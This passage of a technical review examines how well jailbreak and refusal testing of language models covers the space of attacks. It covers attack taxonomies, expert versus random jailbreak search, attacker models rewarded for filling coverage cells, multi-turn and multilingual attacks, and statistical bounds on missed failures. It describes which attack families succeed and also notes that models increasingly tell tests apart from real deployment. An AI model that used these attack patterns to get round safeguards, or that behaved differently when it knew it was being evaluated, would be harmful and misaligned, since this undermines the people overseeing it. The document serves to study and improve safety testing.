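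Refusal rates also depend on the mix of prompts in a dataset. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished work, in which coding models nearly always refused to explain a harmful technique but complied more often when asked for working code. A dataset with more requests for explanations would therefore give a higher refusal rate for the same model.

The review also contains some evidence on syntactic contexts, which SORRY-Bench hardly tests. In the RMCBench dataset, models refused 40% of requests written as text but only 12% of those that supplied code to work from. In RedCode, which asks software agents to carry out risky operations, the agents refused operations described in ordinary language less often than those given as code. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to say that either form is generally safer. An auditor who merged the two datasets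 into a single "code" column would hide this difference.

### Categories missing from the list

An audit's result, like any coverage figure, depends on the list of categories it uses. An auditor can find listed categories that nobody tests, but not categories that the list leaves out.

The matrix has no leaves for stealing information by indirect injection, which Iyer and colleagues describe as a gap in the literature they collected. However, 544 of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases test this attack. The audit was looking for attacks missing from benchmarks, but this one is missing from the taxonomy. The audit also found no test that uses indirect injection to draw out harmful content. Damianakis and Psounis include a dataset, TaskTracker, that plants harmful requests in data and probably belongs in that cell. The 25% figure therefore applies to six benchmarks and isn't an estimate for all public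 tests.

Damianakis and Psounis made a much larger comparison, using 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. They matched 779 to at least one of their six classes, judged that the other 709 described something other than construction, and found none that needed a seventh class. This is good evidence that the six classes cover the constructions people have already named, but weaker evidence that they cover new ones, since all 44 sources could have missed the same constructions.

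Their rules also delay the addition of new classes. A new class must work through a new mechanism, need a different kind of defence, and appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents. These requirements keep the list from filling up with minor variations, but attackers can be using a new kind of construction for some time before any coverage table shows it as a gap.

Iyer and colleagues extracted mentions of attacks from published papers. In papers from the first half of 2026, 20% of the mentions were of attacks that the paper itself introduced, up from 15% in late 2024. Many of these attacks will be variations that fit an existing category, so the figure doesn't show how often the taxonomy needs a new one.

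A search can easily miss even a published dataset, as Young and Moody's did. They searched five databases, followed up about 190 references and kept finding datasets they already had, which they took as a sign that they had found nearly everything. A few days later, they learned of another dataset, ASTRA, when its lead author emailed them. It met all their criteria and became the thirteenth they included. ASTRA was public and its author wanted people to know about it, whereas someone who discovers a useful jailbreak may have good reasons to keep it quiet.

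### The case for a shared list

Despite these limits, a shared list is better than an unstated one. MLCommons argues that without a formal taxonomy, outside auditors can't tell why a benchmark includes some attacks and omits others, or whether it represents the range of possible attacks. Even if a shared list is incomplete, critics can find and correct specific gaps. For example, the omission in the Palo Alto Networks matrix is visible only because the researchers published the number of leaves in every cell.

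Mapping several benchmarks onto one matrix also makes them easier to compare. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT repeat combinations that HarmBench already tests, so adding them does not increase coverage. Adding new benchmarks to the same matrix shows whether they fill its empty cells. This works only if the cells and weights stay fixed, or if someone recalculates the old scores after each change.

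Filling a gap in coverage can also require a new kind of measurement. One service disruption attack made models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while their final answers stayed correct. A judge that reads only the answers would miss the attack, so adding prompts to an existing refusal benchmark wouldn't fill this gap. Iyer and colleagues propose recording response times, costs and the amount of text generated.

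A little evidence suggests that a taxonomy of techniques helps models detect attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations that contained successful jailbreaks. It recognized 60 of them as attempted jailbreaks without the taxonomy and 71 with it. The test included no harmless conversations, so it could not show whether the taxonomy also led to more false alarms. When GPT-5 had to name the techniques in each conversation, it identified only about a quarter of the families present, even with the taxonomy. A developer who used GPT-5 this way to calculate the coverage of old red-teaming transcripts would miss most of what the testers had tried.

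*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* publishes its taxonomy but withholds the attacks. It covers at least one leaf in each of eight categories rather than every leaf. Withholding the attacks makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking which leaves the benchmark covers.

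## Searches for attacks: random, expert and guided by coverage

A few dozen attack techniques form far more combinations than anyone can run, so testers can try only a tiny sample of them. FAR.AI compared choosing that sample at random with having experts choose it when it tested models from four leading developers in June and July 2026.

### How FAR.AI built and filtered its attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* lists 67 techniques, most of which FAR.AI adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The 23 core strategies carry the harmful request and can work as attacks on their own. The 21 augmentations add something around the request, such as a persona. The 17 transformations change the form of the text, for example by encoding it. The six follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply.

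Each attack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, and at most one transformation and one follow-up. FAR.AI allowed only one transformation because models often can't parse a prompt after several, the problem that encodings caused in SORRY-Bench. Since each augmentation can be present or absent, the 21 augmentations alone form 2²¹ sets, or about 2.1 million. FAR.AI counts more than 100 million valid combinations in total. (An attack with eight techniques contains 28 pairs of them, so combined attacks recover some of the saving that makes pairwise testing efficient.)

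FAR.AI tried 1,500 of these combinations. A program assembled 1,000 by drawing the augmentations, transformation and follow-up at random. An experienced red-teamer specified the other 500 by hand, favouring additions that had worked before and leaving out those likely to fail. Each core strategy had about 43 attacks in the random pool and 22 in the expert pool.

Each attack could be used with any of 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half of the goals openly state a harmful purpose, and the other half are technical requests whose content FAR.AI considers harmful whatever the purpose. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in at least one area.

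Trying every attack on every goal would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. FAR.AI used a staged filter instead, and applied it separately to each combination of attack, model and risk area.

| Stage | Goals per risk area | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 to continue |
| 2 | 24 | 12 to continue |
| 3 | 72 | 54 to count as universal |

The first stage takes 60,000 attempts per model, a ninth of the full number, and discards few good attacks. An attack with a 75% chance of success on each goal has only a 2.7% chance of succeeding on fewer than four of the first eight.

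FAR.AI also sent each of the 360 goals to the models in plain form ten times. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 goals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. Repetition alone therefore can't explain attacks that succeed on three-quarters of the goals in an area.

### Equal breadth and unequal yields

The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found, with the share of each pool in brackets.

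| | Random pool | Expert pool |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tried | 1,000 | 500 |
| Core strategies covered | 23 of 23 | 23 of 23 |
| Universal on Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Universal on Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal on GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

FAR.AI says the expert pool contained roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the random pool. The expert pool was half the size, so universal jailbreaks were about 12 times as common per attack for Grok and 26 times for Gemini. A tester would need to try 16 random attacks on average to find one universal jailbreak for Grok and 56 to find one for Gemini. The tester would need only one or two attacks from the expert pool for Grok and two or three for Gemini.

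No coverage figure for these pools predicts that difference. Both pools cover 100% of the core strategies and less than about 0.001% of the complete combinations. The expert pool probably covers fewer of the 67 listed techniques, because the red-teamer left some out on purpose. This approach is much like that of the tester in the earlier example, who uses only the operators that have worked best so far, and here the narrower choice found far more failures per test.

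The random pool helps to explain why. Its additions vary independently of one another, so FAR.AI could estimate each technique's effect as the difference in success rate between attacks with and without it. The techniques that the expert used much more often than the random draw all raised the success rate. Those that appeared only in the random pool had almost no effect or lowered it. A random attack tends to include several additions that don't help, some of which make it less likely to succeed.

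These average effects of single techniques don't show whether two techniques do more together than their separate effects would suggest, which is the main reason to test combinations. Comparing attacks in the random pool that contain both techniques, either one alone, or neither could also help answer this, although 1,000 attacks may be too few to detect a small interaction.

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), combines the random and expert pools and gives totals of 448 for Grok and 249 for Gemini, or 30% and 17% of 1,500 attacks. These shares depend on the proportions of the two pools. If 500 of the attacks were random and 1,000 were expert, and each pool's yield stayed the same, Grok's share would be 53%.

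FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the claim in the press release that they "did not fail once" is broader than that result. An attack that worked on half of the goals in an area wouldn't have counted as universal, and GPT-5.6 Sol had complied with one of the plain requests.

### Where random search was enough

The random pool was much better at showing which areas were weak. FAR.AI calculated each pool's average success rate for Grok and Gemini in the five risk areas, giving ten combinations of model and area. The two pools ranked these in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. With no ties, a correlation that high means that at least seven of the ten kept their place or moved by one.

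FAR.AI concludes that the expert improved attacks on weak points that random search had already found and didn't find different ones. The evidence supports this for risk areas but is weaker for specific weaknesses, because an average for, say, Gemini on explosives doesn't show which techniques worked or on which goals. Some agreement between the two pools was also likely, because they drew on the same techniques and faced the same goals and judge. If the goals in one area happened to be easy, both pools would do well there.

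Even so, a developer with no expert attackers could learn which areas to repair first from 1,000 random attacks, about 0.001% of the combinations. But the developer would badly underestimate what an expert could do. The universal jailbreaks from the random pool also tended to work in only one area, whereas many more of the expert's worked in three or more.

A breakdown by area also matters when comparing versions. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall.

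### Counting near-duplicates

Many of the 385 attacks that worked on Grok may exploit the same weakness. The red-teamer reused favourite additions across all the core strategies, so the attacks in the expert pool are probably more alike than those in the random pool.

FAR.AI measures how similar two attacks are by the techniques they share, after leaving out any technique that every attack contains:

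overlap = techniques in both attacks ÷ techniques in either attack

If one attack uses techniques A, B and C and another uses B, C and D, the overlap is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The overlaps for all pairs go into a table, the matrix R, with a 1 wherever an attack meets itself. Each attack v also has a weight w(v), the estimated chance that it would pass both a quick screening and a longer test of reliability. FAR.AI then calculates two effective sample sizes:

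N(independent) = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

N(corrected) = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w(u) × R(u, v) × w(v)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of attacks, including each attack with itself. The first number is the effective count of successful attacks if no two of them overlap, and the second discounts the overlaps. Dividing the first by the second gives the redundancy factor.

Suppose ten attacks succeed and each has a weight of 1. The first number is 100 ÷ 10 = 10. If the ten have no techniques in common, the second number is also 10 and the redundancy factor is 1. If all ten use the same techniques, the second number is 100 ÷ 100 = 1. If every pair overlaps by 0.5, the sum is 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55 and the second number is 100 ÷ 55 ≈ 1.8, so the ten attacks count as fewer than two.

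The correction becomes more severe as the collection grows. With equal weights and an average overlap of r, the corrected size of n attacks is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

which never exceeds 1 ÷ r. Suppose that the 385 expert attacks on Grok had an average overlap of 0.5 and the 63 random ones an average of 0.2. (These overlaps are invented.) The expert attacks would then count as 2.0 and the random ones as 4.7. By this measure, the random pool would have exposed more separate weaknesses with a sixth as many successes. Someone who wants a working attack would prefer the expert pool, but a developer looking for weaknesses to repair might learn more from the random one.

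FAR.AI doesn't apply the correction to its counts, so the "448 distinct universal jailbreaks" in the press release are different combinations but may not be different weaknesses. It uses the redundancy factor to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search. A simpler estimate divides the money spent on testing by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for hacking requests to Grok and calls hacking the model's weakest area.

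The fuller estimate for hacking, which includes the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable, is $206. That is the highest of the four areas in which random search broke Grok, and chemical weapons is the lowest at $102. FAR.AI notes that the choice of method doesn't change its ranking of the models. But the choice does seem to change the ranking of risk areas within a model, which a developer would use to decide what to repair.

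Shared techniques are also an imperfect sign of a shared weakness. Suppose two attacks depend on the same effective technique, and each adds five different ones that do nothing. They share one technique out of 11, so their overlap is 0.09 and they count as almost unrelated, even though a single repair would stop both. Removing techniques from each attack one at a time would show which ones it depends on, and comparing only those would be more informative.

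### What the judge missed

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, GPT-5.4 mini gives each response three scores from 0 to 1, for how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the goal, and how many items it contains from a list of harmful details. A response counts as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. None of the scores measures whether the response is accurate.

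Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand to check this judge. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the real successes. For a count of universal jailbreaks, missed successes are less of a problem than false alarms. An attack that never worked would still appear to succeed on about 2% of goals, far below 75%, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are very unlikely to come from false alarms.

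The missed successes make the counts too low. If the judge missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack that actually worked on 95% of the goals would score about 73% and fail to qualify. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because so many of the expert's attacks would then have been unlikely to qualify on Grok. They are probably more common when a response is vague or incomplete. Still, they will have pushed some attacks near the 75% threshold below it.

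This matters most in biology, where the judge missed 20 of the 60 real successes in the sample. The judge's errors and the providers' filters are both likely reasons why random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. When FAR.AI sent the plain biology goals, the providers' systems blocked between 81% and 100% of them before the model produced anything. For explosives and hacking, Gemini's provider blocked none. The filters and the judge's errors both lower the measured success rate in biology, and the overall figures don't separate their effects.

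The sample also came mostly from older models. The 600 responses were from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so only Gemini appears in both the validation and the main results. None of the 200 responses from Claude and GPT was a success in the final labels, so FAR.AI couldn't estimate how often the judge misses a success by a well-defended model. The labellers first marked five GPT-5.5 responses as successes that the judge had missed, but a second, blind review reversed all five.

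That second review covered only the 84 responses on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, and it raised their agreement from 86% to 89%. Because nobody re-examined the 516 responses on which they had agreed, the review could only make the judge look more accurate, though probably not by enough to change the ranking of the models.

### Rewarding an attacker for filling empty cells

A model trained only to produce successful attacks also tends to settle on a few reliable ones, which researchers call mode collapse. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, counters this with a grid of risk categories and attack styles. Each cell stores the most effective prompt found for that combination.

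In each cycle, the method picks a stored prompt and has a language model rewrite it to suit the risk category and attack style of another cell. It sends the new prompt to the target, and a judge compares the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The new prompt replaces the current one if it does better, or fills the cell if the cell was empty. Since a prompt competes only with others in its own cell, a very strong attack in one cell can't displace weaker attacks elsewhere.

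Some later methods use no grid or list of categories. They reward the attacking model for prompts that differ in meaning from its earlier ones, as measured by a numerical representation of the text. However, two prompts can differ widely in subject and wording and still rely on the same trick. ORFuzz, the search for over-refusal described earlier, used categories and favoured the ones it had seldom tried.

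A student project at Stanford combined the grid with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a numerical reward. It used ten risk categories and ten attack styles, which make 100 cells. The attacker and the target were both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the attacker could send three messages per conversation. The reward for each conversation was

success + α × coverage bonus − a penalty for drifting too far from the original model

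Success is 1 if a judge finds a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The coverage bonus is 1 for the first success in a cell and 0 for later ones. With α = 0.9, and ignoring the drift penalty, the attacker earned 1.9 for a success in a new cell and 1 for a success in an old one. The students trained an attacker for 500 conversations at each of six values of α, froze it and tested it in 500 more.

| α | Successful conversations | Cells with a success | Successes in the two most common cells |
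|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.4% | 24 | 64.1% |
| 0.1 | 74.8% | 16 | 59.6% |
| 0.3 | 34.6% | 8 | 83.2% |
| 0.5 | 67.6% | 25 | 52.4% |
| 0.7 | 91.6% | 18 | 85.8% |
| 0.9 | 76.4% | 28 | 31.4% |

All six attackers had the same number of test conversations, so the comparison is fair. The attacker with the largest bonus covered four more cells than the one with no bonus, but had 75 fewer successes (382 against 457). Three of the other four bonuses led to fewer cells than no bonus. The results don't rise or fall steadily with α. Each setting had only one training run, so differences of a few cells could easily be due to chance.

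The attacker did better with a changed reward that took away points for returning to a cell once more than half of the last eight attempts there had succeeded. With α = 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5, multiplied by α, it succeeded in 85.6% of conversations and reached 32 cells, the most in the project. The same penalty almost stopped the attacker from succeeding with α = 0.1, and cut the number of cells from 28 to 8 with α = 0.9. A method this sensitive to its settings would take a lot of trial and error to use on a new target.

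The attackers also stopped succeeding in some cells they had covered during training. The one with no bonus succeeded in 35 cells during training but only 24 during the test, because it lost the ability to carry out some earlier attacks as it kept learning. Rainbow Teaming avoids this loss by storing the prompts. A tester using reinforcement learning would do well to save every successful conversation from training, since the final attacker may be unable to reproduce it.

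### Whether a filled cell is a new failure

The students checked whether attacks in the extra cells succeeded repeatedly or only once by luck. They counted a cell as reliable if at least 70% of the attempts in it succeeded. The best attacker, which used the penalty, reached 32 cells, of which 30 were reliable. At the same α without the penalty, 15 of 25 cells were reliable, and with no bonus, 23 of 24 were.

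Several repeatable failures can come from the same weakness. If the target complies with any request written in a certain style, an attacker can fill ten cells of the grid with failures by using that style for ten topics. The SORRY-Bench results for persuasion suggest this could happen.

The labels may also be unreliable. A small language model assigned each conversation to a cell, and even GPT-5 missed most of the attack families in Giarrusso and colleagues' transcripts. If the Stanford labels are similarly poor, some of the additional cells may be labelling errors. The students also used the same judge for training and testing, so the attackers may have learned to elicit responses that this judge wrongly labels as harmful.

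A more direct test would be to train the model to refuse the attacks found in one cell and then rerun the attacks from the others. Cells whose attacks stop working probably exploited the same weakness as the first cell, and cells whose attacks still work exploited a different one. The number of separate repairs needed to stop all the attacks would be a better measure of what the search found than the number of filled cells.

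The project's figures also differ from coverage as defined at the start because they depend on the model's answers. A cell counts only after an attack succeeds, so an empty cell can mean either that the attacker never tried it or that it tried many times and the target always refused. For a well-defended model, most cells would stay empty however thorough the search, so a low score could reflect good safeguards or a poor attacker. Reporting the number of attempts in each cell alongside the successes would distinguish the two.

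### Attacks that adapt to the model

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's replies, because running an adaptive search for every attack and goal would have cost too much. Such attacks can succeed against models that withstand every attack on a fixed list.

Testing with conversations instead of single prompts can also change which model looks safest. Researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that single-prompt attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude models, with rates in the low single digits, while conversations succeeded 11% to 16% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the attack success rate rose from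 about 18% with single prompts to 73% with conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate for single prompts but the lowest of all for conversations, at about 8%.

In the same test, attacks through conversations succeeded most often against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, at 88%. Turning the mode on lowered that rate by more than 40 points, roughly halving it. *AI Security Leaderboard* calls its own choice of high reasoning levels conservative, because models are usually harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. Its results for Grok and Gemini might therefore have been worse at lower settings.

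Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the models released since FAR.AI's tests in July. It uses both single-prompt and multi-turn jailbreaks. The table gives the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

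These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts. A rate of 2.9% could come from a few attacks that nearly always work, which FAR.AI would call universal, or from many attacks that each work occasionally, which it would not count. The table shows that attackers still sometimes succeed against these newer models.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions, partly to collect adaptive attacks. It lists 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 got past a model's safeguards at least once. About three-quarters never succeeded, so the results of a test with only a few human attackers will depend heavily on who they are.

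Skilled attackers with enough time have done better. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every frontier model it tested. Jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. Biology was also the hardest area to break in FAR.AI's random search, although successful attacks that the judge missed may account for part of that.

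## Statistical estimates of the failures testing has missed

A coverage figure describes the tests a tester has run. Some statistical methods use the results of those tests to estimate how many failures remain undiscovered. Most need tests chosen at random, but testers rarely choose refusal tests that way.

### When every test ends in refusal

Suppose a model would comply with a share p of all the prompts that a tester could draw. The chance that n independent random draws all end in refusal is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

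(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of prompts tested. If a model refuses all of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a space of 100 million variants, the bound is about 0.3%, so as many as 300,000 variants could still elicit a harmful response.

FAR.AI's random search came close to this case. It tried 1,000 attacks from more than 100 million combinations and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. If every combination was equally likely to be selected, the result would be compatible with about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. It would also be compatible with none. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the exact form of the calculation gives a lower bound of zero when no harmful response appears. The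 500 expert attacks can't tighten the bound because they weren't chosen at random.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a test would miss a given failure rate. If a model complies with one harmful prompt in 1,000, a benchmark the size of StrongREJECT (313 prompts) finds no failures 73% of the time, and one the size of AdvBench (520 prompts) finds none 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight benchmarks in the paper has 2,100. For a failure rate of one in 100, 299 prompts are enough. The paper recommends that developers who report a clean result also publish the upper bound on the failure rate, since they already have the numbers needed to calculate it. The bound for a clean run of AdvBench is 0.57%.

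These bounds assume that the tester draws prompts at random from the population the claim is about, but researchers pick benchmark prompts by hand. They also assume that the draws are independent. If a tester sends 300 prompts made from ten base requests, and all the rewrites of a request would get the same response, the test amounts to ten observations. The upper bound is then 26% instead of 1%.

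The upper bound on the failure rate also depends on the judge recognizing failures. If the judge misses a quarter of them at random, the bound from 1,000 tests with no recorded failures rises from 0.3% to 0.4%. The model must also behave in the test as it does in use, but Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment.

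A model that rarely fails can still fail many times once millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict such failures from small tests. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce harmful behaviour, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to the much larger number that a deployed model would receive. The forecast depends on past queries being representative of future ones, and the paper expresses hope that this is true for many kinds of risk.

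### Counting the kinds seen once

When a test does find failures, the rare ones carry information about those it missed. Suppose a tester sends a model 2,000 random attacks and sorts the successful ones by the weakness they exploit, counting all refusals as one further kind. Twelve weaknesses appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack reveals a new weakness is

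kinds seen once ÷ observations = 12 ÷ 2,000 = 0.6%

This is because an observation picked at random from the 2,000 has a 12 in 2,000 chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new to someone who had seen only the other 1,999. The next observation comes from the same source, so its chance of being new should be about the same. The tester can expect a new weakness roughly once in 167 further attacks, and less often as testing continues.

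The algebra also shows the direction of the error. If kind i has probability p(i), then on average

- the chance that the next observation is new is Σ p(i) × (1 − p(i))^n
- the share of observations that are the only one of their kind is Σ p(i) × (1 − p(i))^(n − 1).

Each term in the second sum is at least as large as its counterpart in the first, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

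The method fails when every response is a refusal. The tester then sees one kind 2,000 times and the estimate is zero, although by the rule of three the failure rate could be as high as 0.15%. The method also fails when the tester chooses tests for coverage. In the earlier example, the tester put each of 300 tests in a different cell. If the cells are the kinds, all 300 appear once and the estimate is 100%, but only because the tester chose never to repeat a cell. A tester who wants both a broad search and an estimate of what it missed could set aside part of the budget for random draws.

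### Software testing as the discovery of species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this estimate to software from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. It applies the estimate to fuzzing, which means sending a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and the path it takes through the program's code corresponds to the insect's species.

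In his main example, a fuzzer tested a widely used image library for a week. The table shows its progress on the first day.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 0.0007% | 0.00008% |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

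No input crashed the library. Böhme counts a crashing input as a separate species, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper bound on the chance of finding a crash. Counting paths instead of crashes gives him many species even when nothing fails.

The last row comes from another ecological formula, which estimates the number of unseen kinds as

(kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice)

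After 12 hours this gives 447² ÷ 140, or about 1,430 paths in addition to the 4,944 already found. The resulting coverage figure takes its denominator from the data rather than a tester's list, which would be very useful for refusal testing. But the estimate can be too low. After 24 hours it implied about 5,200 paths in total, and by the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392.

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) argues that the statistics don't require software to be continuous, because they estimate how often random inputs will trigger new behavior without predicting what any particular input will do. This responds to a long-standing objection that software is discontinuous, so a tested input reveals little about an untested one, even if the two look similar. The same response would apply to language models.

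The fuzzer in Böhme's example doesn't draw inputs independently, however, because it builds new ones from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well across six programs but failed when the fuzzer made sudden discoveries. Ten minutes into the image library test, the method predicted that the share of program statements reached would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) has since proposed a more systematic check of such estimates.

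Refusal testing has no obvious equivalent of a path. If testers sorted prompts by the neuron patterns that Zhou and colleagues counted in Llama 2's attention layers, nearly every prompt would be a new kind and the estimate would be close to 100%. If they used a dozen broad attack families, they would soon see every family several times and the estimate would be zero. A useful set of kinds would need to fall between these extremes and group prompts that succeed or fail together.

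### Blind spots and undiscovered defects

Two papers from 2026 extend Good-Turing reasoning to deployed systems, and neither applies it to refusals. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measure how much of a system's use falls in situations with too few examples in the data:

blind-spot mass = total probability of situations with fewer than τ examples

With τ = 1, the Good-Turing formula estimates this quantity, which is the chance of meeting a situation absent from the data. A higher τ requires more examples before a situation counts as well supported, which would suit refusal testing because responses vary between tries.

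In both recordings from wearable motion sensors and records of 275 hospital admissions, they found that about 95% of the probability lay in situations with fewer than five examples. They take this agreement as evidence of a general problem in machine learning, but the figure depends on how finely they divided the situations. Dividing a public set of sensor recordings into 78 situations instead of 14 raised its blind-spot mass. When only 275 admissions are sorted by detailed diagnosis codes, most codes will have few examples.

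The published results also don't use the Good-Turing formula. Pal and colleagues set each situation's probability equal to its share of the sample, so a situation that never occurred in the sample gets a probability of zero. Their 95% figure therefore describes situations seen one to four times and includes no estimate for unseen ones.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use the formula to estimate the chance that a user of newly released software meets a defect that testing missed. Their observations are encounters between users and defects, so a defect that affects many people counts for more than one that affects few. A fuzzer's estimate describes what the fuzzer is likely to find, which may bear little relation to how people use the software.

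In simulations with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, and it was below the true chance in 47% of those samples. With 100 encounters, it was below the true chance in 11% of samples.

Data from real use would have to record every encounter with a failure. Public bug lists don't do this, because people usually report a defect only once, however many users it affects. As a result, nearly every defect looks rare. Lists of reported jailbreaks probably have the same problem. A developer's own logs would be better, but they would omit successful attacks that the monitoring missed.

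### Discovery curves

A tester can also plot how many failures have appeared after each additional attempt. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search. The study used 44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 scenarios. In each scenario, an automated attacker tried up to ten strategies, with up to ten messages per strategy. It adapted its messages to the agent's replies and stopped at the first success.

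The discovery curve D(s) is the share of scenarios in which the attacker has succeeded by strategy s. A scenario with no success after ten strategies counts as unbroken so far, since an eleventh might have worked. Talokar and colleagues summarize the curve by adding up its values:

D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

If the attacker breaks half of the scenarios with its first strategy and never breaks the rest, the sum is 5. If it breaks the same half only on its tenth strategy, the sum is 0.5. Both agents have an attack success rate of 50%, but the second takes ten strategies to break instead of one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to single prompts, predicting how many responses a model will generate before an unsafe one.

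In English, the attacker eventually succeeded in 85% of scenarios with Qwen3-Next, 68% with DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% with Gemini 3 Flash, 44% with GPT-5.1 and 29% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking was the same however many strategies the researchers allowed. A separate score measured how much of the harmful task the agent completed. Going from five strategies to ten raised this score by 3 to 5 percentage points for each model, so the attacker was still making some progress when it stopped.

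The researchers also ran the attacks in six other languages with three of the models. They calculated hazard ratios, which compare each language with English on the chance that the next strategy succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. Attacks on Qwen3-Next were less likely to succeed in Telugu and Hindi, while attacks on Gemini were more likely to succeed in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference for any language. Combining the languages gave much worse results than any single language.

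| Model | English | Most successful language | Success in at least one of seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 89% (French) | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 53% (Hindi) | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 69% (Urdu) | 82% |

An attacker who uses all seven languages gets up to 70 strategy attempts per scenario instead of ten, so repetition alone probably explains part of the increase. Even so, a tester who used only one language because the rates were similar in all seven would have missed many of the scenarios that could be broken.

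A flattening discovery curve shows that one attacker is finding fewer new successful attacks, but another attacker may find more. When Talokar and colleagues used a weaker model to plan the strategies, the average task score against Qwen3-Next fell from about 70% to 59%. Using weaker models to write the messages and judge the replies made little difference. A developer with a poor planner would therefore have obtained a lower, more reassuring curve for the same agent.

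### Attackers who choose and share

The main objection to all these estimates is that attackers don't choose methods at random. They start with methods that have worked elsewhere and drop those that fail, as FAR.AI's expert did. A technique that makes up a millionth of the possible variants may be the first one an experienced attacker tries.

Attackers can also share what they find. Suppose one random attempt in a million yields a universal jailbreak, and 10,000 people make 100 attempts each. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it. If that person posts it online, the other 9,999 can use it without searching, so the one-in-a-million rate no longer predicts their chance of success. Ruling out such a rate by random testing would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

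Böhme acknowledges that his estimate covers only attackers with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's. It also excludes weaknesses that the fuzzer could never reach. For example, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery can't find a fault in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. For a refusal test that sends only single prompts, the excluded weaknesses could include those exposed only by attacks spread over several messages.

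The objection is weaker for accidental failures, where someone happens to phrase a dangerous question unusually without searching for a weakness. A random sample of real conversations would give a fairly good estimate of how often the model answers such people.

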